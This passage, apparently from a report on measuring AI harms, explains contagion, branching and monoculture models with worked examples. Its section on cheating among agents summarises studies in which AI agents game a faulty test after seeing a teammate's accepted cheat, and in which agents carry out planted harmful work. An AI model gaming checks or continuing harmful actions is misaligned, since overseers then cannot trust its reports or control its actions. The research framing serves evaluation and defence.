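Suppose the only groups are businesses (rank 1), users (rank 2) and children (rank 3). One type of harm affects only users, and another affects businesses and children equally often. Both have an average rank of 2 and a score of 0.5, so the score can't distinguish them. Averaging ranks also treats every step between groups as equal, which is the assumption the researchers wanted to avoid. They report that the order of harms stays stable when they change the severity ranking, but this can't hold for every change, because reversing the ranking would reverse the order.

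A later paper, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), replaces the group ranks with severity ratings for 1,498 individual incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has a rating for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, through each of three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred from the description), for a total of 44,940 ratings. Keeping the pathways separate helps in studying cascades, because a single score would hide whether the damage was immediate or came later.

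To combine the pathways, the paper extends the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the highest values. A Gini index measures how unevenly something is spread, not how much of it there is, so high values don't mean that these harms did the most damage. If one of 100 incidents has a severity of 5 and the rest have 0, the ordinary Gini index is 0.99. If all 100 have a severity of 5, it is 0, although the total harm is a hundred times greater. Giudici and colleagues conclude only that high values may point to harms that deserve a closer look.

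Both indices have the same gaps as the incident archives, which might omit system B or record all its victims as one incident. Neither calculation includes how many people were exposed to a system or how long the harm lasted. Humanitarian assessors start with everyone who lives in a district and estimate how many are in need, so their surveys can find harms that nobody reported. An evaluator could use the AI indices to choose which harms to ask about, but would then have to survey the people subject to the system.

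## Estimating how far harm spreads through dependent systems

A survey of claimants can find the harm that has already reached them, but the benefits agency may also need to know how much more is on its way. Suppose it discovers that system B has sent 1,000 false fraud flags to the register. If each flag leads to one refused loan and nothing else, the agency can deal with the refusals one by one. If the refusals go into credit files that other lenders read, it may have to recall all the flags at once. A drawing of the harm pathway shows where the flags can go. To estimate how many further errors or losses will follow, the evaluator needs a model, and the choice depends mainly on the available data:

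| Model | Data it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The number of initial errors, and how many further errors each one causes on average | The total number of errors |
| Input-output | How much each institution depends on each of the others | The share of its normal work that each institution loses |
| Financial contagion | Who owes what to whom, and how large a loss each can absorb | Losses and failures at each institution |

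None of these covers systems that fail at the same time because they share a supplier.

### Branching

The simplest model treats errors like cases of an infectious disease. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further wrong decisions that each wrong decision directly causes. If R is 0.5, then 1,000 wrong decisions cause 500 more, those cause 250, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the series adds up to

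total errors = initial errors ÷ (1 − R).

| R | Total from 1,000 initial errors | Total after three rounds | Total if a check stops half of the further errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,875 | 1,333 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 2,952 | 1,667 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 3,439 | 1,818 |

A small error in estimating R matters a lot when R is near 1. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total, but after three rounds the two cases differ by only about a sixth, so an agency that counts early could easily mistake one for the other. The right-hand column shows the value of a check at every handover. When R is 0.9, stopping half of the further errors cuts the total by 82%, while preventing half of the initial errors would cut it by 50%.

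*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that create other agents, and counts only those that receive the authority to act. If each agent with authority creates four others on average and a fifth of those also receive authority, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The agency can likewise split its own R into the number of lenders who read a false record and the share who act on it, to see whether limiting access to the register would help more than persuading lenders to check.

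To estimate R, the agency could trace 200 wrong decisions and count the further wrong decisions they caused. If it finds 160, the estimate is 0.8. Even if only chance makes some errors spread more than others, the 95% range runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. The total for 1,000 initial errors could then be between 3,100 and 13,100.

Spread is often more uneven than that. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is a security study of attacks that pass between AI agents. Among agents infected early enough to have plenty of time to infect others, it found that 43% infected none, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. If uneven spread made the variance in the agency's sample 2.5 times as large, the range for R would reach 0.996 and the upper estimate would be about 250,000 errors. In that case, the agency should publish the range for R and say that it can't put a useful upper limit on the total.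 But when spread is uneven, screening the few most widely read sources can prevent a large share of it.

When R is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite total. In practice, errors stop spreading when time runs out, when there is nowhere new to spread, or when somebody intervenes. R falls as fewer uninfected agents remain, so *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures it separately for agents infected early and late. *FoE* (2026), which models errors within an AI model's chain of reasoning, limits the number of rounds to the number of steps remaining. With R at 1.2 and three rounds left, each initial error leads to 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73 ≈ 5.4 errors in total, including itself.

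All of these totals count decisions, not people. If system B treats a missed deadline as a new sign of fraud, one claimant may account for five of the errors. The evaluator needs to record who each decision concerned before using the total to estimate the burden on claimants.

### Input-output models

The *inoperability input-output model* gives each institution its own figures, whereas branching uses one average for all of them. The model adapts a method economists use to trace how industries supply one another. *Inoperability* is the share of an institution's normal work that it can't do.

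Suppose caseworkers spend so much time correcting system B's errors that the benefits agency handles 10% fewer claims. The city's housing office can't place a family until the agency confirms its income, so it loses half of whatever share the agency loses. The agency in turn needs the housing office to confirm addresses, and loses a fifth of whatever share the housing office loses. With a and h for the two losses,

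a = 10% + 0.2h
h = 0.5a.

Putting the second equation into the first gives a = 10% + 0.1a, so a is about 11.1% and h about 5.6%. Adding up the losses step by step gives the same answer. The agency's 10% loss causes a 5% loss at the housing office. The agency then loses another 1%, the housing office another 0.5%, and so on.

The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and it works like R in the branching formula. If four fifths of the housing office's loss passed back to the agency instead of a fifth, the loop's strength would be 0.4, and the losses would be 16.7% for the agency and 8.3% for the housing office. An evaluator who ignored the loop would report 10% and 5% in either case.

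The percentages still have to be converted into harm to people. If the housing office normally places 1,800 families a year, a 5.6% loss means about 100 families wait longer, and a burden calculation should use that count.

The number of possible dependencies grows quickly with the number of institutions. Twenty institutions have 380, and few of these are recorded. Staff can estimate some, and past computer outages can reveal others, for instance if the housing office placed 30% fewer families in a week when the agency's system was down. The model also assumes that losses at one institution stay proportional to losses at the institution it depends on. But the housing office might accept a bank statement instead, which would weaken the link, or build up a backlog that makes each further delay worse.

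In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an equation of this form on teams of AI agents that answer questions together. They ran each team with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed, to estimate how strongly each agent passes on an error. They then chained these estimates to predict the change in the final answer. Where the team's work looped back, they treated each pass as a separate step.

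The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression directly from the planted error to the final answer. They predicted size much less accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The same language model scored the changes used for fitting and for testing, which may have made the predictions look better than they were.

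A good ranking is still useful for deciding where to intervene. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and used the model to choose which agent to repair, accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. They chose 100 measurements per agent because another 50 made the estimates only slightly more stable. An agency might manage 100 measurements per institution if its drawing has five institutions, but probably not if it has 20.

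### Financial contagion in a network of three banks

Unlike the input-output model, models of bank failures include a limit on how much loss each institution can absorb. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each firm in a network pays when all debts fall due at once. Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, set out the rules: no bank pays more than it has, a bank keeps nothing until it has paid its debts, and a bank that can't pay in full gives each creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

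The table shows an invented network. *Equity* is what a bank would have left after collecting and paying everything.

| Bank | Cash | Other banks owe it | It owes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 80 to B and 20 to C | 10 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 70 to C | 20 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 0 | 120 |

Suppose A loses 50 in cash. It has 60 left to cover debts of 100, so it pays 60% of each, which is 48 to B and 12 to C. B now has 58 to cover a debt of 70 and fails too, although it lost nothing directly. C ends up with 30 + 12 + 58 = 100 instead of 120. The banks have lost 10, 20 and 20, which add up to the original 50.

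As Caccioli and colleagues point out, Eisenberg and Noe's model only redistributes losses. Later versions add the costs of failure, such as the money a bank loses when it has to sell its assets quickly. If each failed bank could pay out only half of what it had, the total loss in the example would rise from 50 to 97.

In these models, a bank harms its creditors only by failing. In DebtRank, a model from 2012, losses spread before a bank fails. When a borrower loses a tenth of its equity, its lenders reduce the value of their loans to it by a tenth. Suppose A loses 1 of its 10 in equity. B writes 8 off its loan of 80 to A and so loses 40% of its own equity. C then writes off 2 on its loan to A and 28 on its loan to B. The total loss is 1 + 8 + 30 = 39, although no bank has failed. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rules, A would have paid everyone in full and the total loss would have been 1.

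*Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) writes the DebtRank equation as a direct loss plus a loss from the network, the same form as the input-output model. The result depends heavily on how strongly lenders react. If they marked down loans by half as much, the total in the example would fall from 39 to 13. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) describes a version with a single parameter that shifts the model from DebtRank to one where only failures spread losses. An evaluator has to estimate that parameter or show results for several values.

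An agency should be careful about borrowing these models for AI errors. Eisenberg and Noe's rules suit money, such as compensation that a supplier owes but can't pay in full. But a false fraud flag isn't used up when one landlord acts on it, so five landlords can each refuse the same tenant. DebtRank is closer to how people treat a suspicion, because a landlord may turn down a tenant who only looks likely to fall behind. However, no source of data on AI systems resembles a bank's list of loans.

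Even for banks, there is little evidence that the models predict real losses. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund have used them in research and stress tests, but *Using Network Interbank Contagion in Bank Default Prediction* (Doyle, 2020) found no earlier study that had checked their accuracy. Doyle used DebtRank to estimate how much equity each US commercial bank would lose through contagion, and added this estimate to standard predictors such as capital ratios. The estimate helped predict which banks failed in the first quarter of 2010, often more than the standard predictors did.

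That is encouraging, but the test was limited. Doyle had to reconstruct who lent to whom, as most such studies do. The prediction model was trained on some of the banks in that quarter and tested on others, which is easier than forecasting a crisis. The test also covered only which banks failed, not how much anyone lost, so it supports using a contagion model to find vulnerable institutions but provides no evidence that the model would estimate the size of the damage accurately.

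Average losses can also mislead. Doyle cites simulations by Gai and Kapadia in which contagion was unlikely in large networks but extremely widespread when it occurred. An evaluator who finds this pattern should report the bad case separately from the average.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

The most detailed measurements of spread among AI systems come from teams of agents, because a researcher can run the same task hundreds of times and change only what the agents see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, though most experiments with several rounds counted the same agent again in each round. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade tricks to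 get around it. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing an accepted cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too.

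Another experiment removed the weakness by controlling what was in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of cheating agents from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for an older one and from 17% to 58% for a third. Each comparison used the same model and the same problems, so the added cheat must have caused the rise. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An R measured with one model may therefore be useless for another.

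When agents cheat after using a shared record, observation alone cannot separate the record's effect from the agents' own inclinations. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The cheating plausibly spread through the library, but some of those agents might have cheated without it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same problem about agents that exchanged exploits on a message board, which they probably would not have found unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

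Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The experiment fixed which agents were the planted cheater's neighbours, but after that the agents' own behaviour determined who saw a cheat. The difference between these rates is therefore weaker evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat than the results of the experiments with a controlled record.

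An evaluator could also easily overestimate R in these networks. Where the honest agents stayed silent, about 21 of the 191 others in each network (11%) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 can't have copied it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Attributing all 21 to the planted cheater would make its R at least three times too high.

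Three rounds later, the share had risen to 30%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid tested only programming tasks with a single faulty test, so these rates shouldn't go into a model of benefit decisions. An agency can copy the design, though, for example by giving caseworkers identical practice files with and without a colleague's wrong decision attached.

Such an experiment measures only one part of R. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) separate how often a first error arises, whether other agents see it, whether they adopt it, and whether they recover. They planted unfinished harmful work in agents' histories and told the agents to continue. Depending on the model set-up, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates measure how often agents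 adopt an error they are certain to see. If 60% of exposed agents adopt an error and each affected agent reaches one other on average, R is 0.6 and the spread dies out. If each reaches three, R is 1.8 and the error can keep spreading.

### Errors in long tasks

An error can also spread within one system when an AI model builds on its own earlier work. In the usual calculation, each step succeeds with the same probability p, so a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to about half after 69 steps.

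In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the 100th turn. They scored each addition on its own, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. The earlier errors had therefore made new ones more likely, and larger models had the same problem.

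The effect was largely absent in models that reason before answering. Many current agents reason this way, so an evaluator should repeat the planted-error test on a system before assuming that its earlier errors make later ones more likely.

The error rate can also vary simply because some steps are harder than others. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzle-like tasks were concentrated on a few hard steps. Suppose 98 steps never fail and two fail 40% of the time. The average success rate per step is 99.2%, so the usual formula predicts that 45% of tasks will succeed, but the true figure is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A person could catch every error by checking just those two steps.

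Published multipliers need careful reading before being used in a model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups and reported error amplification figures of 17.2 for teams of agents working independently and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%. The amplification figure also didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

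### Recovery and human checks

The longer an error goes uncorrected, the further it can spread. Suppose a false flag causes 0.08 further wrong decisions for each month it stays on the register. If the agency takes ten months to remove it, R is 0.8 and 1,000 false flags lead to a total of 5,000 errors. Removing it in five months halves R to 0.4 and reduces the total to 1,667. Faster correction also shortens the harm to the first person affected.

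*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads through a team of AI agents that can also recover from it. In each round, an agent that has accepted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its work with probability β, and drops the claim itself with probability δ. If each agent's work has one reader, the claim initially spreads when β is greater than δ. With more readers, it spreads more easily. For teams in which agents communicated without a central coordinator, the best-fitting values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ, and the claim reached 98% of the team. Xie and colleagues fitted these values to curves they had already observed, so the close match shows that the model can describe the spread, but not that it could have predicted it.

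A check may reduce R by much less than its detection rate suggests. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats (99%), but the rejected work stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 cheated. The benefits agency could face the same problem if it marked a flag "withdrawn" but left it where landlords could read it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the rejected work would have helped.

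Two results suggest that checks work best before an output becomes official. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Reversing the acceptance after an audit reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Human reviewers might do better or worse than these agents, so the agency should measure how many people still act on a decision after a caseworker has overturned it.

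Handing work to a fresh agent can remove much of the carry-over from earlier cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Limiting contact may also help, though the evidence is less clear. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that get AI agents to pass them on. The ideas spread much less when they had to pass through one intermediary to reach the rest of a six-agent team. But the researchers had developed the ideas in teams where everyone could contact everyone, and ideas developed for teams with an intermediary might have spread better. A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. Harmful ideas spread less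 than harmless ones, so an R measured with a harmless test message could be too high for a harmful one.

### Testing a model against a past event

Before using any of these models for a decision, the agency should find out whether it would have worked last time. Suppose a data-entry fault once produced 400 false flags, and a later investigation traced 2,000 wrong decisions in total. The test would go like this:

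1. Estimate R using only the records that existed one month after the fault.
2. Write down the predicted total and its range.
3. Compare the prediction with the 2,000.
4. Compare it also with a simple rule, such as multiplying the initial errors by the ratio from an earlier fault.

If the first month's records suggest an R of 0.7, the model predicts 1,333 errors, a third fewer than the actual total. If the ratio in the earlier fault was four to one, the simple rule predicts 1,600, which is closer. The agency would then have no reason to prefer the model until it found out why the model's prediction was too low. Perhaps some lenders read the register only once a quarter, so the first month's records missed them.

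The true R for this event was 1 − 400 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8. Setting R to 0.8 in the model and then reporting that it fits would not test the model, because some value of R will fit any single total. The agency needs another event for that. The agency should also include faults that caused little trouble in its sample. People remember and investigate the errors that spread, so a sample of well-known cases would make R look too high.

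Many agencies won't have a well-documented past event to study, but they can at least test whether a path exists by sending something harmless along it. Wu and colleagues tested software environments that AI developers often treat as separate by placing new markers in one and reading them from another over the default network connection. With the operator's consent, the agency could add a record for an invented person to the register, then see which lenders' files it appears in and how long it stays there after being deleted from the register. That would measure exposure and recovery, but not how many lenders would refuse a real customer because of the flag.

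## Measuring failures that many systems share

Systems that share a model, training data or a supplier may fail the same people, or fail at the same time, even if no error passes between them. This is *correlated failure*, and an evaluator can't detect it from each system's error rate.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants, which makes 300 wrongful rejections in all. The table shows how many applicants are wrongly rejected zero, one, two or three times.

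| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if all three use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

The shared model affects fewer people than independent errors do, 100 instead of 271. The total harm would be equal if three rejections were exactly three times as bad as one. But an applicant with two other offers loses little from one rejection, while an applicant with no offers stays unemployed. The shared model probably does much more harm, because it leaves 100 people without an offer and independent errors leave only one.

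When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. It may produce *outcome homogenisation*, in which the same people get the same result everywhere.

### Allowing for hard cases

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give every system the same cases and compare the observed share that all of them get wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent. The expected share is the product of the systems' error rates. For the three employers, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, while the observed share with a shared model is 10%.

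Some cases are hard for any system, however, and multiplying the average error rates ignores this. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have unusual CVs. Each employer wrongly rejects 40% of these applicants but only 2.5% of the others, so the average is still 10%. Even if the employers share nothing, all three will wrongly reject the same 200 × 0.4³ ≈ 13 people. An evaluator who multiplied the averages would expect only one such person (1,000 × 0.1³) and would wrongly blame a shared model for the other 12.

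Allowing for hard cases doesn't reduce the harm, since all 13 people are still without a job, but it does reduce how much a remedy would help. If the employers replaced their shared model with three unrelated ones, they would stop shutting out about 87 of the 100 people rather than 99.

It is not easy to tell which cases are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from the answers of 72 language models. Once they allowed for difficulty, the models' excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

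But this method can also hide a real shared fault. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the questions they miss because of it look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, and it appeared only after they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. An evaluator should include systems that are as different as possible, or estimate difficulty from an outside source, such as how often experienced recruiters disagree about a CV. Reporting the expected share both with and without the allowance for difficulty would also help.

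### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues applied their measure to nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The tests used 11 datasets. The table shows four of them, with expected shares calculated from the published error rates.

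| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | Expected share all three get wrong | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| YELP (text) | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The observed share was higher than expected in all 11 datasets, but the ratio between the two can be misleading. It is about 5 for DIGIT and 260 for FLUENT, mainly because errors on FLUENT are so rare that the expected share is close to zero. Comparing the observed share with its maximum, the best system's error rate, also helps. The two datasets are similar on this measure, with DIGIT at 59% of the maximum and FLUENT at 53%.

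Hard cases explain part of the excess in shared failures. Ten people had labelled each image in FER+, and the three systems failed together more often on images that people disagreed about. But they also failed together on some images that nearly everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of cases would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as the average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme.

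Improving one system did little to fix the cases that every system got wrong. Only 10% of a system's improvement was on cases that the other two had also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Amazon's text system, for instance, cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It fixed 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but made new mistakes on 78 others that the other two were already getting wrong.

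Human experts can fail together too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists gave more homogeneous results than two AI models did, but only the models' results varied with skin tone. For the darkest skin, the share of images that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than expected, while for the lightest skin it was 1.5 points lower. A patient with dark skin would therefore gain less from a second opinion if both opinions came from these models.

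### How often language models make the same mistakes

Current language models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a different supplier may therefore give less protection against shared errors as models improve.

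*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 failed on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

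Part of the agreement in both studies probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt people too. Random guessing is too low a baseline for such questions, just as multiplying error rates gives too low a baseline for hard cases.

Results also vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini alone. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses deviated across 62 tasks. The correlation between the Claude and Gemini families was only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Forecasters of any kind tend to err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, which may explain some of the gap. An agency that wants two models to check each other should measure their agreement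 on its own cases rather than rely on a published figure.

### Rejection by many employers

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models by having them choose between pairs of invented job applicants. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had independently rejected half the applicants, about 1% would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after *post-training*, the further training that turns them into usable assistants.

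Most of this rise came from post-trained models agreeing more about whose skills suited the job, which is not evidence of error because the models had to reject one applicant in each pair. The effect of age is harder to defend. The models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, even though their profiles differed only in name and graduation date.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics' models rejected 4% from all ten. Only 522 people applied for that many, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The result is more reliable for the roughly 36,000 people who applied for four positions. The models rejected about 10% of them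 from all four, compared with the 3% or so expected if the decisions were independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%.

Some of this excess may reflect real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well people would have done the job, so they can't tell how many rejections were mistakes. They point out that in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, the share rejected everywhere was what you would expect if the companies had decided independently. But that experiment's designers had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removes much of the variation that would lead separate employers to reject the same person, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary hiring is free of the problem.

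The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications each before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

### Arguments for and against a shared model

A shared model can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what each user had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this for two firms that can both use the same algorithm. Suppose a recruiter identifies an exceptional candidate 50% of the time and an algorithm does so 60% of the time. If two firms each use their own recruiter, and the recruiters err independently, at least one firm will identify the candidate 75% of the time.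 If both use the algorithm, this falls to 60%, because both firms miss the same candidates. It would be highest, at 80%, if one firm used the algorithm and the other used a recruiter whose errors were independent of the algorithm's.

The size of the loss in practice is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare there, but left the question open for other types. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms that all used one randomly chosen language model hired the fewest of the best applicants. Firms that used the latest models from several companies hired the most, although those models made similar errors, so accuracy can outweigh diversity in errors.

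Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since partly defended shared models in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. A candidate whom every firm ranks second may lose the first job but get the next, because the top candidate is no longer available. The three-employer example leaves this out, so it would overstate the harm if the employers later filled their vacancies with people they had first rejected.

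This reply is convincing for jobs but not for benefits. An agency can pay everyone who qualifies, so when a shared model wrongly refuses 100 people, nobody else receives the money. Even with a fixed number of jobs, a model that stays in use may reject the same people year after year, which would prolong the harm to each of them.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, because the results depend on a single ranking rather than on how several rankings interact and which firm hires first. This helps only if someone outside the supplier can inspect the model, and Bommasani and colleagues needed a formal agreement with pymetrics to get their data. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can pool more information than one. They suggest combining them into a single system but doubt whether this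 is practical. The majority vote on Colombian law also shows that a simple combination can do worse than its best member.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Shared suppliers can also make systems fail at the same time, and we can make the same comparison by counting hours instead of people. Suppose three services are each down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a common supplier causes half of each service's downtime, all three will be down together for about 44 hours a year.

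On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. This was not an AI failure, but it shows how to measure a failure that many systems share. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning US hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect cyberattacks, so they had two weeks of earlier data for comparison. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, they report disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%.

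The total depends heavily on the method. One type of scan checked whether a hospital's internet addresses responded, and the other checked the connection through which outside software reaches patient records. The address scans detected 553 of the 759 hospitals and the record scans 299, with only 93 appearing in both. An evaluator using only address scans would therefore have missed 206 hospitals, and one using only record scans would have missed 460. The record scans found 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day beforehand, so the outage probably caused about 122 of them.

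To get closer to measuring harm, four researchers tried to work out what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They classed 239 of them (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. The scans that detected the disruptions can't show whether any patient was worse off, because a hospital may have had a working backup, and a short interruption may not have delayed anything important.

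Outages vary greatly in length. The median interruption in the record scans was 5.1 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto emergency procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million.

The CrowdStrike update also disrupted banks, factories, ports and thousands of flights, and scans of this kind can't measure the cost of those disruptions. Multiplying a firm's hours of downtime by its usual hourly revenue would often overstate its losses. Some sales are lost for good, such as seats on a cancelled flight, but other business is only delayed, as when a bank processes most of its payments the next day.

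### Outages of AI services

For AI services, the most common figures are counts of user complaints, which don't measure what people lost. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the site Downdetector received 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2025. Much of that rise reflects the growing number of users. For ChatGPT, typical daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although its user base was very large by then.

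Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, comes closest to measuring an effect. Wu compiled a register of AI outages in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when traders release new trading programs and every trade those programs make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to about two thirds of normal. It was equally low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual, which suggests traders depend on AI to write their software but not to run it.

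The rebound suggests that the outage delayed much of this work instead of preventing it. The drop is also not necessarily a harm, since some of these programs make money at the expense of other traders.

Other evidence suggests that people can cope with short interruptions. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that found no significant overall effect on Italian programmers' output. However, people may have more time to find a substitute during a ban than during an outage.

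A substitute helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went four days without language models, mentions that a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT along with many other services. An agency that pays for a second AI service as a backup should therefore check which suppliers the two services share.

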